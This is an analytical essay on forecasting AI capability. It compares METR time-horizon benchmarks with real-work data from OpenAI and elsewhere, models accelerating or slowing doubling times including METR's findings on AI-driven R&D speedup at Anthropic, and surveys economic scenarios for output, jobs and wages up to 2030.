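The constant gap delays every threshold by about 14 months. The widening gap delays the threshold for a week of work by 29 months and the threshold for a year of work by 53. Both cases start from the same 4 hours, so distinguishing them takes at least two measurements of real work, made the same way at different times.

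### Arguments for each case

The gap between benchmarks and paid work may stay constant if messiness handicaps old and new models equally. A vague request makes a task harder than its length suggests, which lowers the horizon without necessarily changing how fast it grows. In METR's data, requiring 80% success instead of 50% also lowers the horizon but leaves its growth rate about the same.

For its 2025 paper, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves. This is direct evidence for a constant gap, but only over a narrow range of messiness, because no task had more than 8 of the 16 features.

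The gap between benchmark results and paid work may widen as tasks get longer. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, goals change during a project, other people get involved, and they may disagree about whether the result is good. These complications matter more in work that takes weeks than in work that takes an hour.

The gap between the benchmark horizon and the real-work horizon may depend on the length of the task. If the gap doubles whenever tasks become four times as long, the benchmark horizon has to grow eightfold for the real-work horizon to grow fourfold, so three doublings on the benchmark correspond to two on real work. A benchmark doubling time of 4.3 months would then become about 6.5 months on real work. The gap could look constant on METR's shorter tasks and still widen as AI moves on to longer ones.

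### Records of real use at OpenAI and Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in paid work is large and growing. From data on how employees use AI, he estimates that the length of task AI completes with 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

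According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have taken. Nobody timed people doing these tasks. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The November report from OpenAI gives these estimated rates of success without human help:

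| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. The length of task that agents complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, so agents also improved at real work at OpenAI while benchmark results improved.

We can get a rough doubling time by fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these four numbers, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

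| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam counts five points on Epoch AI's similar index as one doubling. If the same rule applies to OpenAI's index, that rise is a doubling every 3.7 months. At that rate, the gap between benchmark progress and paid work would have grown over the seven months by a factor of about 1.4 at 50% success and nearly 3 at 80%.

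The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had completed 30% of the 4–8 hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes and a doubling time of under 5 months. Doing worse on long tasks would lengthen the estimated 80% horizon because it makes the fitted curve steeper. The 50% doubling time would only fall from 5.0 months to 4.6.

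Naam's own estimate may not share this weakness, because he had OpenAI's monthly series. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Google published data for only one period, so its data can show a gap but not whether the gap is widening.

### How far to trust the company data

Much of the 33-fold gap may come from how the two sides measure human time. Newcomers whom METR timed on its own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the code, this difference accounts for 2.3 to 4.2 of the 5 doublings in the gap. Naam accepts that familiarity could explain up to about a tenfold difference. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of about threefold.

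The growth rates have a different problem because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in those choices. Such changes matter because success rates vary widely by task. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of tasks building research infrastructure and 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only monitoring and writing code to run finished models, increasing monitoring's share from 50% to 70% would raise the average success rate from 52% to 63% with no improvement in the agents.

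The bias can also make progress look smaller than it is. OpenAI found that researchers delegated more ambitious work as the year went on, and a harder mix of tasks would hide some of the agents' improvement.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, since they tend to be weakest at the work that is hardest to judge. In the first half of 2026, people also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours. A forecaster who counted those as AI successes would get a much longer horizon than one who counted only unaided work. Both numbers could be useful, because an employer may be glad to have an agent that needs one correction a day.

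### Tasks that need judgment and tasks that cost more

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes work that no program can score. Newsroom America describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same models can complete software tasks that take a person about a week, so this gap is large. It is harder to tell how the gap is changing. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show progress, but they aren't numerical, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

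METR has also tried measuring difficulty in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

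The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human work at the $150 an hour METR assumed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The test was demanding because the models started from a version that volunteers had already improved 77 times. No doubling time can be calculated, because the older models' horizon was zero. Still, the pattern fits the argument for a widening gap, since METR finds that agents do well on cheap, simple problems and fall behind people as the budget grows.

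### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench tests AI on real bugs from open-source projects and counts a fix as correct if the project's tests pass. A March study by METR, linked in its *Progress Report* (2026), found that project maintainers would not merge many of the fixes that pass. METR also says that AI scores on the kind of task METR uses drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

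Such rejections shorten the horizon much more at high success rates. Suppose maintainers reject 10% of passing work, whatever its length. On a curve as steep as those METR has fitted to recent models, the 50% horizon falls by a factor of 1.3 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.4. If they reject 30%, the 50% horizon falls by a factor of about 3, and there is no 80% horizon, because even the easiest work is accepted only 70% of the time. The gap at 50% would still be constant as long as the rejection rate was. The larger effect at high success rates may partly explain why Naam, who uses the 80% horizon, finds such large differences.

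Productivity studies measure whether people finish work sooner with AI. METR found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers. In April 2025 o3 already had a time horizon of 110 minutes, so models could do respectably on benchmarks without helping on real work. METR's follow-up suggests that more recent models do speed developers up.

METR no longer trusts the size of that effect. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to make that work much faster. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is hard to interpret. METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data showed. The change from a slowdown to a speedup is good evidence that benchmark progress partly carries over to paid work, but it doesn't establish the rate at which it does.

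Code that engineers have merged shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that would have taken more than 24 hours. These contributors were directing AI agents, so the figure measures what people do with AI rather than what AI does alone.

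METR investigated research across Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI, as Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI mainly assisted researchers rather than working independently, so AI can be valuable to an employer well before it can complete long real tasks unaided.

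### Objections to the benchmark itself

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to show whether AI can replace workers. Its evidence comes largely from METR's own paper. Programs score every task, no task involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. METR replies with the messiness comparison, which supports the growth rate but doesn't defend the level of the horizon against Witkin's criticism.

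He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people from its own circles. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that this, too, affects the length of the time horizon much more than its growth rate.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% success a low bar and notes that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR's 80% horizons only partly address this objection, because OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons on real work. Marcus is also right that software results do not establish what AI can do in other occupations.

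In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had earlier rejected measuring a problem's difficulty by how long it takes an expert. Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed, but it is a natural unit for an economic threshold because employers pay for people's time. The objection is stronger against treating the horizon as a measure of general intelligence than against using it to estimate when AI could do a month of software work.

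### Which case the evidence favours

The evidence favours a widening gap between benchmarks and real work, weakly at 50% success and somewhat more strongly at 80%. METR's messiness comparison suggests a constant gap, but it covers older models and fairly tidy tasks. The OpenAI data, which cover current models and real work, suggest slower growth than the benchmarks do. But they come from one company over seven months, and a change in what researchers delegate could explain the whole difference at 50%.

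The date when AI can do a month of work at 50% success depends more on the size of the gap than on whether it widens. The horizon estimated for OpenAI's agents in October 2026 is 2.2 hours, which is 6.2 doublings short of a month. If the gap stays constant and the horizon doubles every 3.7 months, AI reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, more than a year after the benchmark trend does. With the 5-month doubling time estimated from OpenAI's own tasks, the date is about May 2029. For a year of work, the same two doubling times give late 2029 and late 2030.

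## Projections in which the doubling time itself changes

Every date so far assumes that the doubling time stays the same until AI reaches the threshold. But if AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before, which is called superexponential growth. Doublings may instead take longer if developers run short of computing power, money, electricity or data.

### When each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the last

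Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it. The doublings then take T, rT, r²T and so on, and the wait for N of them is

w = T × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(N−1)) = T × (1 − r^N)/(1 − r)

When r is below 1, r^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the wait never exceeds T/(1 − r), however high the threshold is. With r at 0.9, that limit is ten times the first doubling time. The formula gives infinite capability at the limit, which is impossible, so it must fail before then. When r is above 1, there is no limit, and the wait grows quickly as the threshold rises.

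An r of 0.9 is consistent with recent history. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024, and METR's latest estimate is 110 days. Roughly five doublings separate the two estimates, and 185 × 0.9⁵ is 109. But METR changed its tasks twice in that period, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

The next table starts from a 40-hour time horizon in September 2026, with a first doubling of 4.3 months. The waits are in months.

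| Threshold | Doublings | Speeding up, r = 0.9 | Constant | Slowing, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month of work | 2.1 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Year of work | 5.6 | 19 | 24 | 31 |
| Ten years of work | 9.0 | 26 | 39 | 58 |
| A hundred years of work | 12.3 | 31 | 53 | 96 |

The date moves by about two weeks for a month of work and by years for a hundred years of work. For r close to 1, the shift is about (r − 1) × N(N − 1)/2 doubling times, so it grows roughly with the square of N, the number of doublings. Nayebi's basic-income threshold is only 2.5 doublings away, and an r of 0.9 or 1.1 would move his moderate date by less than a year.

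Early measurements barely distinguish the three paths. After nine months, the horizon would be 188 hours if growth were speeding up, 171 if it were constant and 159 if it were slowing. The highest is 18% above the lowest, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13. After two years, the horizons would be about 8,600, 1,900 and 1,000 hours, which a test with tasks that long could tell apart.

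Epoch AI ran into this problem with real data. Several upward-bending curves fitted its measures well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started with a one-time jump and was two to three times as steep. If that fit is right, the doubling time fell once and then stayed constant, so the constant-rate formula still works with a smaller T. Past scores aren't enough to tell whether the doubling time will keep falling, so forecasters have turned to models of what causes progress.

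### How compute and research feedback combine

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, presents a model simple enough to work through by hand. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so L researchers provide L/(1 − f) of labor on each remaining task. Each remaining task gets twice as much human labor when AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as much when AI does 99% of them.

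Better software also lets developers get more capability from the same computing power. Kwa calls this efficiency S. Multiplying it by compute, C, gives effective compute, and f rises along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute grows. Software improves at the rate

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The first two factors together represent research output. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly it responds to labor and compute, respectively, and β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. The feedback runs through f. Better software automates more research, which leaves more human labor for each remaining task and so improves the software further.

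Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold. At the midpoints of his other ranges, α is about 0.21, ζ is 0.69, β is 0.65 and AI does 37.5% of the tasks. Software gets harder to improve as S rises, so research output has to grow by 5^0.65, or 2.8-fold a year, to keep software efficiency growing 5-fold. In 2026 the growth in compute raises research output 1.93-fold, the growth in staff 1.16-fold and new automation 1.07-fold. Together they raise it 2.4-fold, less than the 2.8-fold needed, so software growth slows despite the feedback.

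With β at 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range of 0.3 to 1, output would need to grow only 1.6-fold and software growth would speed up. The break-even value is about 0.54, well inside that range, so these estimates leave open whether the doubling time was shortening or lengthening at the start of 2026.

The feedback strengthens as f rises, but the small labor exponent weakens its effect. Raising automation from 37.5% to 99% gives each remaining task 62 times as much human labor but increases research output only 2.4-fold. Compute growing 2.6-fold a year produces the same increase in output in about 16 months.

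Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. At the midpoint values, effective compute must rise about two-million-fold, which would happen by the autumn of 2031 if it kept growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). The full model's date is about a year later, mainly because improvements get harder and because Kwa assumes that compute growth drops to 2-fold a year around 2030 and keeps falling.

He built the model in about 15 hours from what he calls educated guesses, and he deliberately made it conservative. In the model, for example, AI never fully automates the last few tasks. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. He doubts that the model can be tested on earlier data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

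### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model than Kwa's, with 33 parameters instead of 8. The model takes projections of computing power and human staff as inputs. It adds the work of AI agents to that of human programmers to get total coding labor, which helps determine how fast software efficiency rises. More efficient software then makes the agents better at coding.

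The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. After that, progress depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

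The model originally used the time horizon to set how capable an automated coder must be, so the date depended on a judgment about which horizon is long enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

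An even larger uncertainty is whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. One parameter in the model controls this, much as r does in the formula above. METR notes that changing this parameter could move the projected arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The group therefore looked for a better measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they project the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20, and that the uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. It would therefore grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028.

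This measure has a clearer threshold but a very uncertain starting level. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current uplift, from a METR experiment, is 1.04. With that starting level, the gain is 0.04 instead of 1, and the automated coder is 8.9 doublings away, in 2030.

In the full model, the doubling time of uplift also shrinks as AI approaches full automation, because each doubling requires automating fewer additional tasks. Under Kwa's rule, automating a fraction f of tasks gives a speedup of 1/(1 − f), so going from 50% to 75% automation doubles the speedup from 2 to 4, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20. In the AI Futures model, unlike Kwa's, the automation curve passes 100%, so AI eventually does all the coding.

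In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a one in ten chance that it would come after October 2070.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, changed these forecasts. METR had access to scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also drew on other evidence, and Zvi quotes it as saying it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

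According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The timing fits METR's guess, since the speedup began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at a time. By August, Claude was also doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

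Staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR considers such reports hard to interpret, but they are consistent with progress only doubling in speed, because with Kwa's midpoint exponent of 0.21, 12 times as much labor makes software improve only 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster. The benchmark result is easier to examine, but it has a credible alternative explanation. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to give a one-time jump. Allowing for that, he estimated an acceleration of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher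 Buck Shlegeris replied that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the main reasons are mostly redacted.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself raised the possibility that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. The study also covers only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. An acceleration of 1.4 on those tasks seems well supported, and 1.9 is plausible but depends more on trusting METR.

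### From an acceleration to a date

The index rises in proportion to the logarithm of capability, so an index that climbs 1.9 times as fast means doublings that come 1.9 times as often. A doubling time of 7 months becomes 3.7 months. If the same factor applies to the time horizon, starting again from 40 hours in September 2026, the dates are:

| Acceleration | Doubling time | Month of work | Year of work |
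|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | Late 2027 | Early 2030 |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 5 months | Summer 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 1.5 (low end of interval) | 4.7 months | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 3.7 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 2.8 (high end of interval) | 2.5 months | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

The 3.7 months is close to the 3.6 months that METR measured for time horizons in November. METR's figure already includes the faster growth, so dividing it by 1.9 would count that growth twice. The agreement depends on using 7 months as the baseline. Greenblatt's estimates for 2024 and 2025 average a little over 5 months, and dividing that by 1.9 gives 2.8 months, a shorter doubling time than METR has measured. Time horizons may not have accelerated as much as Anthropic's index did.

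These dates assume that the acceleration happens in a single step. If AI is causing it, better AI should shorten the doubling time again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, and in one calculation it puts the factor for May at 1.2. If both figures are right, the doubling time fell by 29% in six months.

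With a constant r, the doubling time falls linearly with calendar time, by (1 − r) months each month. A doubling time that fell 29% in six months would reach zero after another 14 months, around January 2028. If the rough estimate for May had been 1.4 instead of 1.2, the doubling time would reach zero in the spring of 2029, more than a year later.

In the AI Futures Project's more elaborate calculations, Lifland and colleagues kept only the existing model's simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Among those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They got later dates when they also required a match with the May figure. A simple extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and one based on staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

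All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in November it estimated that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of that scenario.

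There are reasons to treat these dates cautiously. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, an acceleration of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Such an unlikely result favors the model's fastest simulations, but it is also evidence that the model is wrong, and selecting those simulations does not change its equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. Several of their simpler methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

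In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Why the doubling time could lengthen

Compute can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely, because developers have to pay for it. If chips improve by 35% a year, increasing compute 2.6-fold a year requires spending to grow about 1.9-fold. A company that spent $20 billion on compute this year would spend about $140 billion in three years and $14 trillion in ten, or roughly half of current US output. Growth in compute would hit this limit later if chips improved faster, and could hit a limit sooner if electricity ran short.

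Slower compute growth also slows software research, since researchers need compute for experiments. At Kwa's midpoint values, compute growth of 2.6-fold a year nearly doubles research output each year, while growth of 1.25-fold a year, the rate his model reaches in 2058, raises it by only 17%.

Another argument is that reinforcement learning has given AI a temporary boost. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* describes a path on which the doubling time goes from 3.5 months back to 7 by the end of 2026. The reasoning is that developers can expand reinforcement learning faster than their total compute only while it is a small share of the total. If reinforcement learning starts at 5% of training compute and grows 10-fold a year while the total grows 4.6-fold, its share reaches 11% after one year, 24% after two and 51% after three. The share would exceed 100% in the fourth year, so reinforcement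 learning's growth has to slow by then.

The arithmetic is sound, but the timing depends on the starting share, which companies rarely publish. Progress had not slowed by November, and Kwa points out that developers have already scaled one thing after another, including pretraining, reinforcement learning for agents and the computation a model uses when answering. Finding one or two more things to scale could keep progress going.

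The one-time jump that Ord sees in Mythos would fade in a similar way. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the same forum, suggests that if Anthropic trained Mythos with more compute than the company's own trend implied, later models may return to a slower pace. The post's guess of about 10²⁷ calculations for Mythos is roughly on Epoch AI's long-run trend for the industry, so the jump may not have been unusual, though it could still have been above trend for Anthropic.

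Some delays would matter most if AI research became very fast. Developers have to train a new model before they benefit from a better training method. The AI Futures Project's August revision added this step, which made very rapid acceleration less likely. Lifland suspects that a shortage of data would push the dates back a little. Halstead suggests that AI's honesty and judgment may improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit the gains in coding.

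METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. If METR is right, limits on these inputs will come too late to have much effect on when AI reaches a one-month horizon, but they could still delay a one-year horizon. If the horizon doubled every 3.7 months until the end of October 2027 and every 7 months after that, AI would reach a one-year horizon around the end of 2028 instead of the middle of that year.

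## From AI capability to output, jobs and revenue

A longer time horizon lets AI do more of the tasks that people do now, but national output rises only if businesses use AI for those tasks and get more done as a result. Nayebi's basic-income threshold leaves out most of these steps because it holds the automated share fixed. Estimates from models that include these steps vary widely. In one set of scenarios for 2030, the increase in US output from AI ranges from less than 2% to nearly a third.

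### From task length to the automated share

Suppose the share of work in tasks longer than h hours is proportional to 1/h, and AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon but no longer ones. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the work left for people. If AI can already do half the work in an occupation, one doubling raises that share to 75%, and four raise it to 97%. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, four doublings take about 14 months.

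More generally, the share could be proportional to 1/h^k, where a larger k means long tasks are rarer. Each doubling of the horizon then automates a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the remaining work. For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts k at 1.31, with a range from 0.52 to 1.87.

| k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Doublings from 50% to 97% | Time at 3.6 months each |
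|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 7.7 | 28 months |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 14 months |
| 1.31 | 60% | 3.1 | 11 months |
| 1.87 | 73% | 2.1 | 8 months |

The central estimate rests on the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of two to four hours lowers k to 0.73, and including everything above one hour lowers it to 0.52, the bottom of the range. The top of the range, 1.87, comes from real issues in open-source projects, but METR had asked the developers to submit issues of two hours or less. Leaving out long tasks makes them look rarer than they are, so 1.87 is probably too high. The central estimate may also be too high, because METR has no measured human times above 18.5 hours. METR also chose how many long tasks to include, so the mix may not match any real job's.

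The share of work an AI can do also depends on whether we count tasks or hours. Suppose tasks last from 1 to 2,048 hours and the number longer than h hours falls as 1/h. An AI with a 32-hour horizon can do 97% of the tasks, but those tasks contain only 45% of the hours. The few tasks of 32 to 64 hours contain as many hours of work as the many tasks of 1 to 2 hours. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds the same 9% of all hours instead of halving the hours that are left.

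Employers pay for hours, so hours, the slower measure, are the relevant one for output. The exponent of 1.31 is already based on hours. The same paper gets an exponent of 1.34 for GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, but there it can only count tasks. If task lengths follow an exact power law, the exponent for hours is one less than the exponent for tasks, which would make it 0.34 for GDPval. Each doubling of h would then automate only 21% of the remaining hours. Outside AI research, the work left for people may therefore shrink much more slowly than the 1/h rule suggests.

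### How the remaining tasks limit output

Even if AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks, the others still take time. The economist Benjamin Jones uses this argument in a 2025 model of AI and research. In a simplified version, total productivity compared with a world without AI is

P = 1/(u + (1 − u)/λ)

where u is the unautomated share and λ is how many times as productive AI is as people on the tasks it does. This is a harmonic mean, the kind of average that gives a car's speed over a whole journey. A driver who covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour cannot average more than 60, however fast the other half goes. In the same way, P cannot exceed 1/u.

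Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks and is twice as productive as people on them. Then P is 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11. The table shows how P changes from there if AI's productivity keeps doubling, the unautomated share keeps halving, or both.

| Further doublings or halvings | AI's productivity doubles | Unautomated share halves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 1.82 |
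| 2 | 1.21 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.82 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 24.9 |

In the first case, AI becomes 32 times as productive as it was, but output rises by only 12%. Further doublings, however many, would add less than half a percent. Wider automation alone raises output more, but P stays below 2 because AI is only twice as productive as people. Output rises sharply only when AI becomes more productive and automation also widens.

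The same limit applies to whole industries. If software were 2% of the economy, automating all of it would raise output by at most about 2%. If cognitive work were 30% of the economy, automating all of it would raise output by at most 43%, or 3.6% a year if the automation took a decade.

A ceiling of 1/u on output, where u is the unautomated share, assumes that production needs every task in fixed proportions. If businesses can partly replace slow tasks with fast ones, the ceiling is higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the general formula as u^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at 0.5, an unautomated share of 80% allows output to rise by 56% instead of 25%, and each halving of the share quadruples the ceiling. Neither formula includes discoveries by AI that could help people with the tasks they still do.

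### Three paths to 2030

The formulas above leave out how widely businesses use AI and what happens to the workers it replaces. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, include both. Their estimate of AI's effect on productivity starts from the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. They multiply this by diffusion, the share of that work for which people actually use AI, and by the productivity gain where they do. The scenarios for 2030 differ in all three:

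| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where used | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
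| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |

All three paths begin in mid-2026, with AI affecting 14% of tasks and people using it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. From there, the share of work done with AI doubles about every 28 months in the modest scenario, 14 months in the substantial one and 9.5 months in the extreme one. METR's time horizon has been doubling more than twice as fast as that share does in the extreme scenario.

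Because the inputs multiply, low diffusion can offset high capability. If AI in the extreme scenario affected as many tasks but people used it for 20% of that work instead of 60%, the direct productivity gain would be about a third as large.

The unemployment figures depend on how AI is used and how the labor market adjusts, as well as on what AI can do. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that 90% of AI use replaces workers instead of assisting them, that no new tasks appear for people, and that displaced workers find it much harder than usual to change occupations. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. Workers as a whole earn about as much as they would without AI, since they receive a smaller share of a larger economy. Nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

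The extreme scenario looks slow compared with the 1/h rule. Cognitive work makes up 62% of employment, so AI affects about 22% of it at the start and 80% by 2030. The unaffected share halves twice, from 78% to 20%. Under the 1/h rule, that would take two doublings of the time horizon, or about seven months at METR's latest rate, but in the scenario it takes three and a half years. Some of the difference comes from the starting figure, which counts the tasks for which people already use AI rather than all the tasks it could do. The rest suggests that the 1/h rule is much too fast for the economy as a whole or that the extreme scenario is far from the fastest possible.

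Korinek and colleagues chose these capability paths instead of deriving them from a measure such as the time horizon, and they assign them no probabilities. The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is one reason they stop at 2030. New ideas from AI-assisted research raise labor productivity by less than 1% in every scenario, partly because, in the model, research does not speed up automation. Korinek and colleagues think this estimate is probably a lower bound.

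### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model includes a strong feedback loop through investment, which Tom Cunningham summarizes in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Investment pays for computing power, which makes AI capable of more tasks. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest at each point to make households as well off as possible over their lifetimes.

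With its default settings, GATE projects world output growth of 30% a year by 2035. In the model, growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario has growth of about 15% with AI involved in the same share of work.

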